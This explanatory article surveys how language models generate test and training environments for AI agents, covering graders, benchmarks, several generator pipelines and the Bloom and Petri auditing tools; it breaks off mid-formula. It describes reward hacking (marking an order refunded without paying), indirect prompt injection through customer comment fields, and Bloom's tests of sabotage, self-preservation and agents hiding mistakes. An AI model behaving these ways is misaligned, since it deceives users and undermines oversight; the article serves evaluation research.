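# Evaluation environments generated by language models, and their possible use against deployed agents

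## Agents, environments and graders

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do a job in steps. At each step, the model calls a tool (such as a web search, a database query or a computer command), reads the result and chooses the next call. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer requests and move information between office programs. Before giving an agent access to real accounts, developers usually test it in an artificial copy of a workplace, where mistakes do no harm. They give it a task there and check the result. People used to build these test environments by hand, but language models increasingly write them, including the program that checks the result.

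### A refund in an online shop

For example, an agent might work for a small online shop with a database of customers, orders and payments. The agent has five tools: it can look up a customer, look up an order, read the refund policy, issue a refund and send the customer a message. Its instruction is to refund order 1047, a blender that arrived broken. When the agent stops, a short program checks the database to confirm that order 1047 now has the status "refunded", that exactly one payment of 40 dollars went back to the customer's card, and that no other record has changed.

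The *environment* is everything the agent acts on and observes: the five tools, the data, and the rules for how the data change when a tool runs. The *grader* is the program that checks the database at the end. A *task* consists of the instruction, the environment's starting state and the grader. One environment can be used for many tasks. For example, the same shop could be used for a task about an exchange, or for one about a refund that the policy forbids, where the correct result is an unchanged database.

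The *state* of the shop is the full contents of its database at one moment. An *action* is a tool call with its arguments, and an *observation* is whatever the tool returns. In a successful run the agent might look up order 1047 and read that it cost 40 dollars and arrived six days ago. It fetches the policy, which allows refunds on broken goods for 30 days. It issues the refund, which changes the order's status and adds a row to the payments table, and the tool returns a confirmation. Then it writes to the customer and stops. The record of all this is the *trajectory*. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, treat it as a series of turns:

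$$\tau = \big(o_0,\ (r_1, a_1, o_1),\ (r_2, a_2, o_2),\ \ldots,\ (r_T, a_T, o_T)\big).$$

Here $o_0$ is the instruction together with whatever the agent sees first. Each inner bracket is one turn, consisting of the model's reasoning $r_t$, an action $a_t$ and the resulting observation $o_t$.

The states do not appear in that sequence because the agent sees only what its tools return and has to infer the rest. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore describes an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. Its core is a transition rule, $\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each possible next state once the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. A second rule determines what the agent observes, and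 a third assigns a reward. The agent chooses its next action from the history of its observations and actions. In the shop, the transition rule is trivial because a valid refund call on order 1047 leads to one particular next state with probability 1.

The shop is a cut-down version of a real *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks on which people compare models. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a store with 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which write to the database. In one of its tasks a customer wants to return a water bottle and asks how much money two different choices would save. The score is

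$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

with both factors either 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome, and the second only if the agent's messages contain the two amounts. How the conversation went makes no difference.

There is good reason to check the database rather than the agent's account of what it did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, where success depends on whether the reservation exists. But a check on the final state also misses some errors. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can issue a return without first asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the store's policy, and still get full marks. The retail tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) have a stricter grader. For the return of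 a delivered order, it can require the right actions with the right arguments, the right reply, the right final state and no forbidden change, all at once.

Stricter graders can reject good solutions. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. The guide recommends writing a *reference solution* for every task, a known way of completing it that passes the grader. This proves that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer, but the grader may still reject others.

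Running a task once also reveals little about an agent, since a language model can respond differently to the same input. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that $k$ separate attempts at a task all succeed. A shop that handles thousands of refunds would care more about this than about the success rate on a single attempt. If $c$ of $n$ attempts succeed, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, and the benchmark reports the average over tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

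### Two notations for the same three parts

Recent papers use mostly matching symbols for the instruction, environment and grader. Singh and colleagues use the triple $\mathcal{T} = (I, E, G)$ for a task. $I$ stands for the instruction and $G$ for the grader, which returns 1 for success. The environment, $E$, is typically a container, a sealed-off computer system that the tester can restart from scratch. The separation matters to them because their software, AGNI, changes $E$ but not $I$ or $G$.

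Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawEnvKit*, present a generator of test worlds for personal assistants that work across email, calendars and files. They write $E = (P, M, C)$. $P$ is the task in plain language, so it corresponds to $I$. $M$ is the set of tools together with a log of every call, and corresponds to the environment. $C$ is the grader, a list of checks $c_i$ with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and the score of a trajectory $\sigma$ is

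$$R(\sigma, E) = \sum_i w_i \, c_i(\sigma, \mathcal{O}),$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the log. For the shop, $C$ might give 0.7 for a refund call with the right order number and 0.3 for a message that tells the customer the amount. An agent that refunds the order and writes to nobody would then score 0.7, where the all-or-nothing rule of τ-bench would give it 0 if the message was part of the job.

The match is imperfect because $M$ contains no description of states. This omission is deliberate, since it lets a language model write a valid $(P, M, C)$ without working out how each tool changes the data. A correct check on the final state would require working that out, so ClawEnvKit's graders rely on the log. The server produces the log, so an agent gets no credit for a call it described but didn't make.

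The terms also vary between papers. In ClawEnvKit the whole triple is an "environment", while in AGNI the whole triple is a "task" and only the middle part is the environment. A thousand environments in one paper may therefore be a thousand tasks in a handful of environments in another. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, found that the companies that build and buy environments use the terms just as loosely. The narrow sense is more useful because it makes it possible to say that an environment is sound but its grader is broken.

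### The cost of building by hand

Making these tasks properly takes a lot of human labour. The 130 web-search tasks in *Mind2Web 2* (2025) and their graders took at least 1,000 hours to make, or nearly eight hours per task. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long office and creative jobs on a desktop computer, trained annotators designed about 90% of the tasks from start to finish. Two other people then had to complete each task before it could be included. XLANG Lab, which made the benchmark, writes that "scaling the benchmark remains costly."

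Barber and Denain report that commercial environments usually cost 200 to 2,000 dollars per task, with a replica of a website costing about 20,000 dollars and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack about 300,000. One founder they interviewed said the hard part is managing experts and controlling quality, rather than finding the experts.

Benchmarks are expensive to build, so they cover few domains. τ-bench had two, retail and airlines, which Yao and colleagues chose partly because they could invent the data and policies using common sense. They named medicine, tax and law as harder domains for later. People designed the tools, rules and tasks, but GPT-4 wrote the code that filled the database.

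One way a finished benchmark goes stale is by leaking into training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repairs from public code repositories, and model developers train on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some of the tasks. Good scores therefore partly reflected memorization.

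The same researchers audited 138 problems that one of their models could not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject working solutions. These roughly 82 problems make up a sixth of the benchmark, and three expert engineers had reviewed each one before release. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation on July 8, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* recounts. Any comparison between machine-made and human-made tasks should therefore recognize that the human standard is not very high.

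A benchmark also goes stale when agents get too good at it. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on the checked version of the first OSWorld. XLANG Lab responded with *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, whose tasks take a person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes before. At release, the same model completed 20.6% of them. The harder tasks keep the benchmark useful for longer, but making them took all the labour described above.

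This is usually called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines it as the point where a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the top models, and analyses 60 text-based benchmarks for factors associated with it. Age and scale strongly predicted saturation, and keeping the test set private did little to prevent it. Most of the 60 benchmarks were not agent environments, so the finding may not carry over in full. If it does, private test sets won't prevent saturation in agent environments either, and someone will have to keep making new ones.

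A *generator*, an automated pipeline in which a language model produces environments and tasks, is appealing because it can cost little. Li and colleagues put the model fees for ClawEnvKit's 1,040 environments at 80 dollars, about eight cents each. The quality of such environments is less certain. XLANG Lab tried using a language model to suggest tasks for *OSWorld 2.0* and repeatedly got unrealistic files, shallow tasks that strung unrelated operations together, and designs that overlooked other valid solutions and so encouraged cheating. The group kept the model only for brainstorming. A researcher at an AI company complained to Barber and Denain that people use AI coding tools to produce many buggy website copies that are useless for training.

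That complaint mentions training because developers use the same environments for training and evaluation. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely. Developers also collect successful trajectories and train models to imitate them. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

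A bad grader gives a wrong score in a test, but in training it also makes the agent worse, because the agent learns whatever earns the score. If the shop's grader checked only the order's status, training would favour an agent that set the status to "refunded" without sending any money. This is called reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed said resistance to it was the most important mark of quality.

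### What a generator has to get right

Language models have written exam questions for years, but environments are harder to generate. A question about the shop might give the refund policy and ask whether a broken blender qualifies. It has one answer, which a reader can check in a minute. An environment has to respond sensibly to whatever the agent does, including things its maker never thought of, such as refunding the order twice or looking up a customer who doesn't exist. Each response then affects what the agent does next. In their survey, Li and colleagues call this a closed loop, as opposed to an open loop, where the model answers and nothing happens. A fault in an environment can therefore go unnoticed until an agent takes the sequence of steps that leads to it.

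Generators produce two main kinds of environment. A *code-based environment* runs as ordinary software, so the same action in the same state gives the same result unless its builder has added randomness on purpose. ClawEnvKit's services, for example, return an error on a quarter of calls to test how agents cope. In a *simulated environment*, a language model plays the users and makes up the tool responses while the test is running. The survey's terms for the two kinds are symbolic and neural. A simulated shop needs no database code and can respond to any request, but it may give the price of order 1047 as 40 dollars and, ten steps later, as 45 dollars. Many environments combine the two approaches. For example, τ-bench runs its database as code and has a language model play the customer.

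An agent deployed in a real shop also has an environment, and outsiders write part of it. Customers fill in the comment field on an order, and suppliers send in the product descriptions. *Indirect prompt injection* is an attack in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read while working for someone else. If a customer writes a command in the comment field and the agent obeys it, the customer is directing the shop's agent.

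A program that can generate a convincing simulated shop, with orders and comments, could perhaps also generate one that misleads an agent. This leaves open when an evaluator can trust a generated environment as a test, and whether someone can use the generator against deployed agents.

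## Generators that write an environment as code

The parts of an environment have to be consistent with one another. For example, a task about refunding order 1047 needs a database that contains the order, a tool that can refund it and a grader that checks the right record. A developer who builds one environment by hand can fix mismatches along the way, but a generator produces hundreds or thousands of environments through separate calls to a language model, and a mismatch in any of them can make a task impossible or its score meaningless. Generators differ mainly in which part they write first and how they make the rest fit it.

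### Agent World Model

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent World Model, a pipeline that uses GPT-5 to write environments in the usual order of software development. The pipeline starts with what users want to do, then builds a database and tools that let them do it.

The pipeline begins with the names of 100 popular websites. Given a few examples, the model proposes new websites and apps, each with a description. A separate model call rejects any that aren't mainly for creating, reading, updating and deleting records. Shops pass because invented orders and prices work as well as real ones, while news sites fail because their value lies in articles, which a model can't usefully make up. The pipeline also removes near-duplicates and limits crowded categories such as e-commerce. This leaves 1,000 scenarios, including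 real services such as Gmail and invented ones such as TailCart, a pet-supplies marketplace.

Next, the model writes ten tasks for each scenario. Each task is one sentence with all the details the agent needs, such as a product name or an amount. The agent is already logged in and must be able to complete the task through tool calls, without clicking through pages. One example in the prompt is to search a store for "laptop" and add the cheapest result to the cart.

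The tasks come before the database because they determine what it has to contain. For instance, a task about cancelling an order implies an orders table with a status column. If the model designed the database first, it would have to guess which tables were needed, and a later task might depend on one it had left out. The prompt tells the model to create only the tables that the tasks require, which keeps the job small enough for it to manage. The drawback is that the environment may support only what its ten tasks need. If a shop's tasks never mention exchanges, for example, its database may have no way to record one.

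The model then writes the database schema (the tables, their columns and the links between them). The average environment has 18.5 tables. They start out empty, which would make most tasks impossible, so the model next identifies what data each task needs and writes matching records. A refund task needs a paid order, for example. The prompt also requires records that a search should not return, and spare records that the agent can safely delete. The databases are still small, with an average of 129 records, or about seven per table, whereas the store in τ-bench has 1,000 orders. Finding one order among seven is easier than finding one in a real shop's database.

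The model first writes a specification that lists every tool, its inputs and what it returns, and then writes the code for the tools. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of Python. In pilot runs, Wang and colleagues found that a model often produced tools that were inconsistent with one another when it wrote this much code without a specification. The specification also serves as the agent's documentation. The finished tools run on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

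Finally, the model writes verification code for each task. This code compares the database before and after the agent's run and reports the relevant changes. A language model, GPT-5, then reads this report and the agent's trajectory and chooses one of four verdicts: completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error.

Wang and colleagues defend this choice with cases where either half alone would go wrong. In one, the database looked the same before and after the run, so a strict program would have recorded a failure, but the trajectory showed that the agent had succeeded. In another, an error message led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the wrong copy. Every later call succeeded, which could have misled a judge that saw only the trajectory, but the database comparison showed that the intended event had not changed.

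### Repairs, costs and output

The pipeline runs the schema, the sample data and the tool code as soon as the model has written each one. If one fails, another model call turns the error message into a short diagnosis. The pipeline adds the diagnosis to the original prompt, and the model tries again, up to five times. The pipeline accepts a schema or sample data if no more than about 10% of the statements fail, but it accepts tool code only if the tool server starts. If no attempt meets these conditions, the pipeline keeps the best one and moves on.

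| Stage | First-attempt success | Cost per 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | not run | $0.43 |
| Tasks | not run | $0.56 |
| Database schema | 88.3% | $3.59 |
| Sample data | 88.2% | $13.75 |
| Tool specification | not run | $23.74 |
| Tool code | 86.8% | $12.81 |
| Verification code | not run | $2.21 |
| Total | | $57.09 |

Most failures were easy to fix, and the average number of attempts was about 1.1. On a sample of 100 environments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the tool code to run 99% of the time, while Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, did so 77% of the time.

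Success here means only that the code ran. The tools pass if their server starts, answers a health check and lists them, so a refund tool that paid the customer twice would pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their repair loop catches runtime errors but doesn't check the logic more deeply. When GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the environments, it reported at least one bug in 74 of them. The pipeline also has no reference solutions for its tasks, so there is no proof in advance that an agent can complete them.

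The pipeline turned its 100 seed names into 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks. If one sample corresponds to one environment, each environment cost about 57 cents and the whole set about 570 dollars. The total is within the range that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave for a single commercial task, although it covers only model fees, not the researchers' time. The tool specifications cost nearly twice as much to generate as the code that implements them.

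### ClawEnvKit

Agent World Model selects its own subjects, so it is of little use for testing an agent on one particular job. ClawEnvKit, the generator for personal-assistant tasks, starts from a plain-language request and passes it through three modules.

The *parser* turns the request into a structured specification. The specification names the services the task will use, such as email or a calendar, and gives a difficulty level. It also breaks the request into small units of three types: actions for the agent to carry out, objects that have to exist in the environment, and constraints on what the agent may do. "Schedule a meeting without deleting anything" would yield an action and a constraint.

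The *generator* module receives this specification and returns a complete task file with the instruction, the tools, the starting data, a weighted list of scoring checks and a list of forbidden behaviours. It normally uses a library of mock services, which are small programs that imitate products such as an email account or a helpdesk. If the library lacks a service the request needs, the module designs one, builds and tests it, and asks the user to confirm the design. It also creates any documents or images the task needs. To avoid repeating tasks, it changes which action each task focuses on and shows the model the names of the last ten tasks.

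The *validator* receives the task file and the parser's units, and either accepts the file or returns a list of problems. It first runs 12 structural checks. For example, there must be at least three scoring checks and one safety rule, the weights must add up to roughly 1, and no safety rule may forbid an action that the scoring requires. Then it checks coverage:

- An action must exist as a tool, and a scoring check or the written instructions for a model judge must refer to it.
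- An object must appear in the starting data, the agent's instruction or the judge's instructions.
- A constraint must have a safety rule or a scoring check that enforces it.

Finally, ClawEnvKit calls a model to look for tasks that make no sense, such as fetching tomorrow's emails. If the file fails any check, ClawEnvKit regenerates it up to three times before giving up.

This tracing ensures that no part of the user's request is missing from the finished task, but not that the check for each part is good. For example, an object counts as covered if the agent's instruction mentions it, even if the starting data do not contain it.

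### The shop, from one line to a runnable task

Suppose the owner of the online shop types, "Test whether an agent refunds a broken item under our policy and tells the customer, without cancelling the order." ClawEnvKit could handle this request as follows.

The parser finds two actions (issue a refund, send a message), two objects (the broken item, the refund policy) and one constraint (do not cancel the order). The library has email but no order system, so the generator module designs one that can look up an order, read the policy, issue a refund and cancel an order. Once the owner confirms the design, the new service becomes part of the library for future tasks.

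The module then writes the agent's instruction: a customer's blender, order 1047, arrived broken, and the agent should deal with it according to the policy and let the customer know. It loads the order and the refund policy with the same details as before, and adds a second order from the same customer. It also writes four scoring checks:

- 0.15 if the log shows that the agent read the refund policy
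- 0.30 if the log shows a refund call with order number 1047
- 0.15 if the log shows a message to the customer
- 0.40 for the quality of the message, as judged by a language model

One safety rule forbids any call to the cancellation tool. The validator confirms that the weights add up correctly and that each of the parser's five units has a counterpart in the file. ClawEnvKit then starts the mock services in a container with no internet access, and the task is ready to run.

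When the agent finishes, Li and colleagues compute its score as

$$R = \text{safety} \times (0.8 \times \text{completion} + 0.2 \times \text{robustness}).$$

Safety is 1 if the agent kept to every safety rule and 0 otherwise, so a single violation reduces the whole score to 0. Completion is the weighted sum of the scoring checks. The mock services are designed to return errors, and robustness is the share of these errors after which the agent successfully repeats the same action within the next five log entries.

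Suppose the agent refunds order 1047 and writes to the customer but never reads the policy. The judge gives the message 0.9, so completion is $0.30 + 0.15 + 0.40 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. If the agent recovered from one of two errors, robustness is 0.5, and the overall score is $0.8 \times 0.81 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.748$. If it had cancelled the order at any point, the overall score would be 0.

An agent that refunded the blender twice could get the same 0.748, because the check only requires a refund call with the right order number. The grader described at the start for this shop would have caught the mistake, because it required exactly one payment of 40 dollars. ClawEnvKit has a check that counts calls, but it applies only if the model that writes the task includes it.

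The judge is Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. It receives a summary of the log as well as the agent's final answer, so it can detect when the agent describes something it never did. Li and colleagues want fixed rules to determine most of every score, so they cap the weight of judged checks at 55% of the completion score, or 65% for tasks that work with files. Completion makes up 80% of the total score, so the judge controls at most 44% of the total under the 55% cap, but it can control 52%, more than half, in tasks that work with files.

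The robustness term didn't separate strong agents from weak ones, because every model that Li and colleagues tested scored 100% on it. It also defaults to 1 when no errors occur, so an agent that stopped without calling any tools would break no rules, meet no errors and score at least 0.2.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ClawEnvKit's 1,040 environments in about 18 hours for 80 dollars. Each ClawEnvKit environment is a single task built on mostly ready-made services, while each Agent World Model environment is a whole application with ten tasks. The cost per task is similar, at roughly eight cents for ClawEnvKit and six for Agent World Model.

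### Other starting points

Other generators begin from existing tasks, from tool documentation or from the solution. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts from two published collections of tasks for tool-using models, API-Bank and ToolACE. A model infers what kind of environment each task must take place in. After removing duplicates, the pipeline plans each environment's state, rules and tools and writes them as a Python program. It produced 191 environments with about 7,000 tasks.

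EnvScaler fills the database before it writes the tasks, whereas Agent World Model writes the tasks first. Song and colleagues point out that an agent can't cancel an order that doesn't exist, so they have the model look at the existing orders and write a task about them. This makes it likely that a task will refer to existing records, while Agent World Model's sequence makes it likely that the database will have the tables a task needs. Neither sequence guarantees that the task is solvable.

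An EnvScaler environment costs about a dollar, including 77 cents for 100 rounds of testing in which one model makes calls and another inspects the results. Each task adds about six cents. To grade an agent, EnvScaler breaks the task into a checklist and writes a small function to check each item. The agent's score is the share of these functions that the final database passes.

*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) starts from written descriptions of tools. A model draws a graph in which an arrow from one tool to another means that the first tool's output can serve as the second's input. The pipeline takes random walks through this graph to produce sequences of tool calls, then merges them and makes them harder by adding reasoning steps, such as totalling a list of prices. A model then writes starting data and a task to fit each sequence. The pipeline runs the sequence on the database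 and saves the final state as the correct result, so every task has a reference solution. Song and colleagues object that tasks written backwards from tool sequences are often poor. AutoForge's set is also small, with 10 environments and 1,078 tasks, and Wang and colleagues note that it has not been released.

*AutoGym*, a generator from Amazon (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), plans the solution to a task before it builds the database. Given a domain and a list of tools, it writes a blueprint that states how to reach the answer, which information the environment must contain and how to check the result. In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are "hitting the mark this quarter". The blueprint requires the agent to find 96 deliveries, work out that 78 were on time (81.25%) and compare this with a 90% target in a separate policy table. AutoGym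 then adds distractions, such as an 85% target that applies to a different measure and a results page that shows only the first 50 deliveries. It calculates the correct answer by running the solution on the finished database, because the figures a model proposes while writing may be wrong.

Planning the solution also lets AutoGym adjust the difficulty of its tasks, by hiding more of the relevant details or adding distractions. A task counted as hard for Claude Opus 4.6 if the model's average score over eight attempts was below 0.3. By that measure, 39% of AutoGym's tasks were hard at higher difficulty settings and 10% at lower ones, compared with 21.5% of a set of tasks written by human experts. Noronha and colleagues also ran Agent World Model's method with the same tools, and 90% of the resulting tasks were easy for Opus 4.6. This comparison comes from the makers of a rival system, but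 it is consistent with Agent World Model's small databases and fully specified instructions.

Some of the difficulty of generated tasks can come from faults in the tasks. Repairs and exclusions cut AutoGym's harder set from 350 tasks to 280, and the share that counted as hard fell from 57% to 39%. Tasks of this quality are expensive, at 100 to 200 dollars for a batch of 50, or two to four dollars each.

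| System | Starts from | Limits on coverage | Independence from existing benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 100 website names | Apps built around records; no news or search sites | High, since no benchmark tasks go in |
| EnvScaler | Existing task collections | Settings that those tasks imply | Lower, since the collections may resemble later tests |
| AutoForge | Tool documentation | Tools that someone has already described | Depends on the tools; Cai and colleagues count τ-bench as "in-domain" |
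| ClawEnvKit | A plain request | What users ask for, mostly through mock services | High for a new request; low for the published set |
| AutoGym | A domain and tools, then a solution plan | Best for tasks with a definite answer; higher cost | High when it starts from a domain alone |

ClawEnvKit's published task set is less independent than its method because Li and colleagues modelled the set on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of 104 human-written tasks. They also compared the quality of the two sets. For each Claw-Eval task, ClawEnvKit identified the services used and wrote ten new tasks with the same services. It copied none of the text, but the 1,040 new tasks inherit Claw-Eval's implicit definition of what a personal assistant does.

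Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) needs even less input than Agent World Model. One agent, the synthesizer, picks a domain, such as a day spa, and writes a database, tools, an easy task, a grader and a reference solution. The grader must return 0 on the untouched database and 1 after the pipeline replays the reference solution. This check catches tasks that are complete at the start and graders that reject the reference solution. A second agent then attempts the task 20 times. If its success rate falls within a target range, the synthesizer moves on to a harder version, up to five levels in all. This process produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains.

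A reference solution doesn't rule out a lenient grader, though. In the easiest spa task, a customer wants one massage, and the grader awards full marks as soon as it finds a matching booking. An agent that booked two massages with two therapists would also pass. The difficulty levels also depend on the agent that sets them. GPT-5-mini, which set them, solved 25% of the hardest tasks on average, but the stronger GLM-5.1 solved 79%.

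A generated environment can look plausible even when many of its tasks are impossible to complete. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 websites from short descriptions. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible before any repairs. Checking links, data and workflows, and repairing what failed, raised this to 94.8%.

A generator can also produce many environments that are all of the same type. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe EnvScaler and AutoForge as increasing the number and variety of tasks within one shared type of environment. Likewise, each of the 1,000 applications in Agent World Model is a set of text-based tools on top of a database. Their subjects differ, but none requires an agent to read a chart or deal with a web page.

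### Results on human-built benchmarks

If agents learn something general from generated environments, training in them should improve results on tests that people built. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning in 526 of their environments to train Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. These sizes are small by current standards. They then tested the trained models on three benchmarks. BFCLv3 measures whether a model calls tools correctly, τ²-bench adds telecom customer support to τ-bench, and MCP-Universe uses real online services. The table gives the percentage scores before and after training.

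| Model | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 54.9 → 64.5 | 15.8 → 22.6 | 6.2 → 6.7 |
| 8 billion | 53.8 → 65.9 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 6.7 → 11.2 |
| 14 billion | 61.3 → 70.2 | 36.7 → 39.0 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

All nine scores rose, but by very different amounts. The percentages for MCP-Universe imply a test of 179 tasks, so the smallest model's gain there is one extra task. On BFCLv3, most of the improvement came from single requests. In the multi-turn part, which is closer to an agent's real work, the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 39.4% to 38.0% and the 8-billion-parameter model gained about one point. Wang and colleagues also sorted the larger model's BFCLv3 results by the number of tool calls required, and found that it gained 26.7 points on the tasks with the fewest calls and 1.1 on those with the most.

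Training also lowered some scores. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 76.4% to 70.8% on the part of BFCLv3 that tests whether a model refrains from calling tools that don't fit the request. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because their reward penalised refusals and always encouraged tool use. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the domain closest to the shop, the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 65.4% to 63.6%.

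The comparison with EnvScaler is also mixed. Models trained in EnvScaler's environments did better on τ²-bench, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 39.4%, against 33.5% for Agent World Model. But on BFCLv3 the EnvScaler model scored 36.8%, well below the 53.8% that the same model scored without extra training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tasks EnvScaler starts from may overlap with τ²-bench, which would give it an advantage only on that benchmark.

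Song and colleagues have some evidence against overlap as a general explanation. They trained one model on the half of their environments that most resembled BFCLv3's multi-turn tasks and another on the half that least resembled them, and the two scored almost the same. But they ran this test only for BFCLv3, so it doesn't resolve the suspicion about τ²-bench. Their BFCLv3 results also cover only the multi-turn part, where the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 28.9% to 41.9%. They leave out the single-turn parts, where Wang and colleagues found the collapse.

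Prime Intellect reports a larger gain from a lower starting score. A model that had not yet learned to use tools rose from 18.9% to 52.3% on BFCLv3 after training on 4,417 recorded conversations from Prime Intellect's environments. GLM-5.1, a much stronger model, generated the conversations, so some of the gain may come from imitating that model, in which case that part would have appeared with other tasks too.

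The number of environments also matters. When Wang and colleagues trained the 4-billion model in only 10 of their environments, its scores fell sharply, probably because it adapted too closely to them. The scores recovered with 100 environments and rose further with 526.

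## Generators that play the environment during the test

A language model can simulate a shop by writing the customer's messages and the tools' replies as the test runs. Yangjun Ruan, Honghua Dong and colleagues released an early example, ToolEmu, in 2023. GPT-4 simulated the tools, so the researchers could see what an agent would do with a bank account, for example, without building a banking system or risking any money. A second mode steered the simulation towards situations where the agent was likely to cause harm.

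### Bloom and Petri

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a general tool, released by Anthropic in December 2025, that measures how often a model shows a behaviour the researcher describes, such as flattering users or resisting shutdown. If the owner of the shop wanted to know whether the agent hides its own mistakes from customers, Bloom would test for this in four stages.

In the first stage, *understanding*, a model reads the owner's description and any example transcripts, then writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it comes about. The later stages reuse this account, which keeps the models on topic and makes them less likely to refuse on safety grounds. In the *ideation* stage, a model writes scenarios that could bring out the behaviour. Each describes the situation, the customer, the agent's instructions and tools, and what the behaviour might look like. For example,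 the agent might discover that it has refunded the wrong order just as the customer writes to ask whether everything went through.

During *rollout*, a model plays both the customer and the tools, responding to whatever the agent does until the behaviour appears or the turns run out. Finally, in *judgment*, a model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the agent showed the behaviour. A meta-judge then uses the scores and summaries to write a report on the whole set. The main result is the elicitation rate, usually the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

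The model that plays the customer tries to provoke the behaviour, so the elicitation rate doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. A rate of 30% would mean that the shop's agent hid its mistakes in 30% of the conversations that Bloom wrote to provoke this.

A configuration file called the seed holds the description, the example transcripts, the choice of model for each stage and the other settings. Bloom normally writes new scenarios every time it runs, so there is no fixed list of questions to publish with a score. Gupta and colleagues instead tell researchers to always cite the seed with their results.

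The attraction of this approach is its speed. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to design, refine and generate tests of four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage on instruction, resisting shutdown (self-preservation), and favouring their own work when judging it. They compared 16 models, running 300 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total. Some differences between models were very large. For self-preservation, Anthropic reports elicitation rates of 85% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 10% for the newer Opus 4.5.

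Petri, which Anthropic released two months before Bloom, also has one model play the user and the tools while another judges the transcript. But a researcher gives Petri a specific situation to explore, and the judge scores many kinds of behaviour at once. The model running the audit can rewind the conversation and try something else, which helps it find problems that nobody had thought to look for. Bloom runs many scenarios about one known behaviour, without rewinding them, and counts how often the behaviour appears.

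In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The handover coincided with Petri 3.0, which Anthropic says integrates Bloom. In the merged version, users can edit the generated scenarios before running them (Meridian Labs, *Petri Bloom*).

### Checking Bloom's scores

No one knows how often a given model flatters its users, so Bloom's figure can't be checked against a correct one. Gupta and colleagues instead used hidden instructions to give Claude models ten odd habits, such as defending the moral worth of inanimate objects or growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. They then checked whether Bloom scored the altered models higher than the originals, using 50 conversations per model and repeating the test three times.

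Bloom distinguished the altered model from the original for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read those transcripts and found that the original model promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so Bloom may have been right in all ten cases.

This was a fairly easy test, though. The altered models often showed their habits very strongly. Defending objects, for instance, rose from almost none of the conversations to about 70%. Bloom also received the same description of each habit that the hidden instructions used, so it was testing for exactly the right behavior. A habit that a model picked up in training might be rarer and might not match the researcher's description so well.

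The scores also depend on the judge. To check it, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score the same ones. They compared the results using Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and asks whether two scorers put the transcripts in the same order. If $R$ is the list of ranks from the judge and $H$ the list from the human, the correlation is

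$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(R, H)}{\sigma_R \, \sigma_H}.$$

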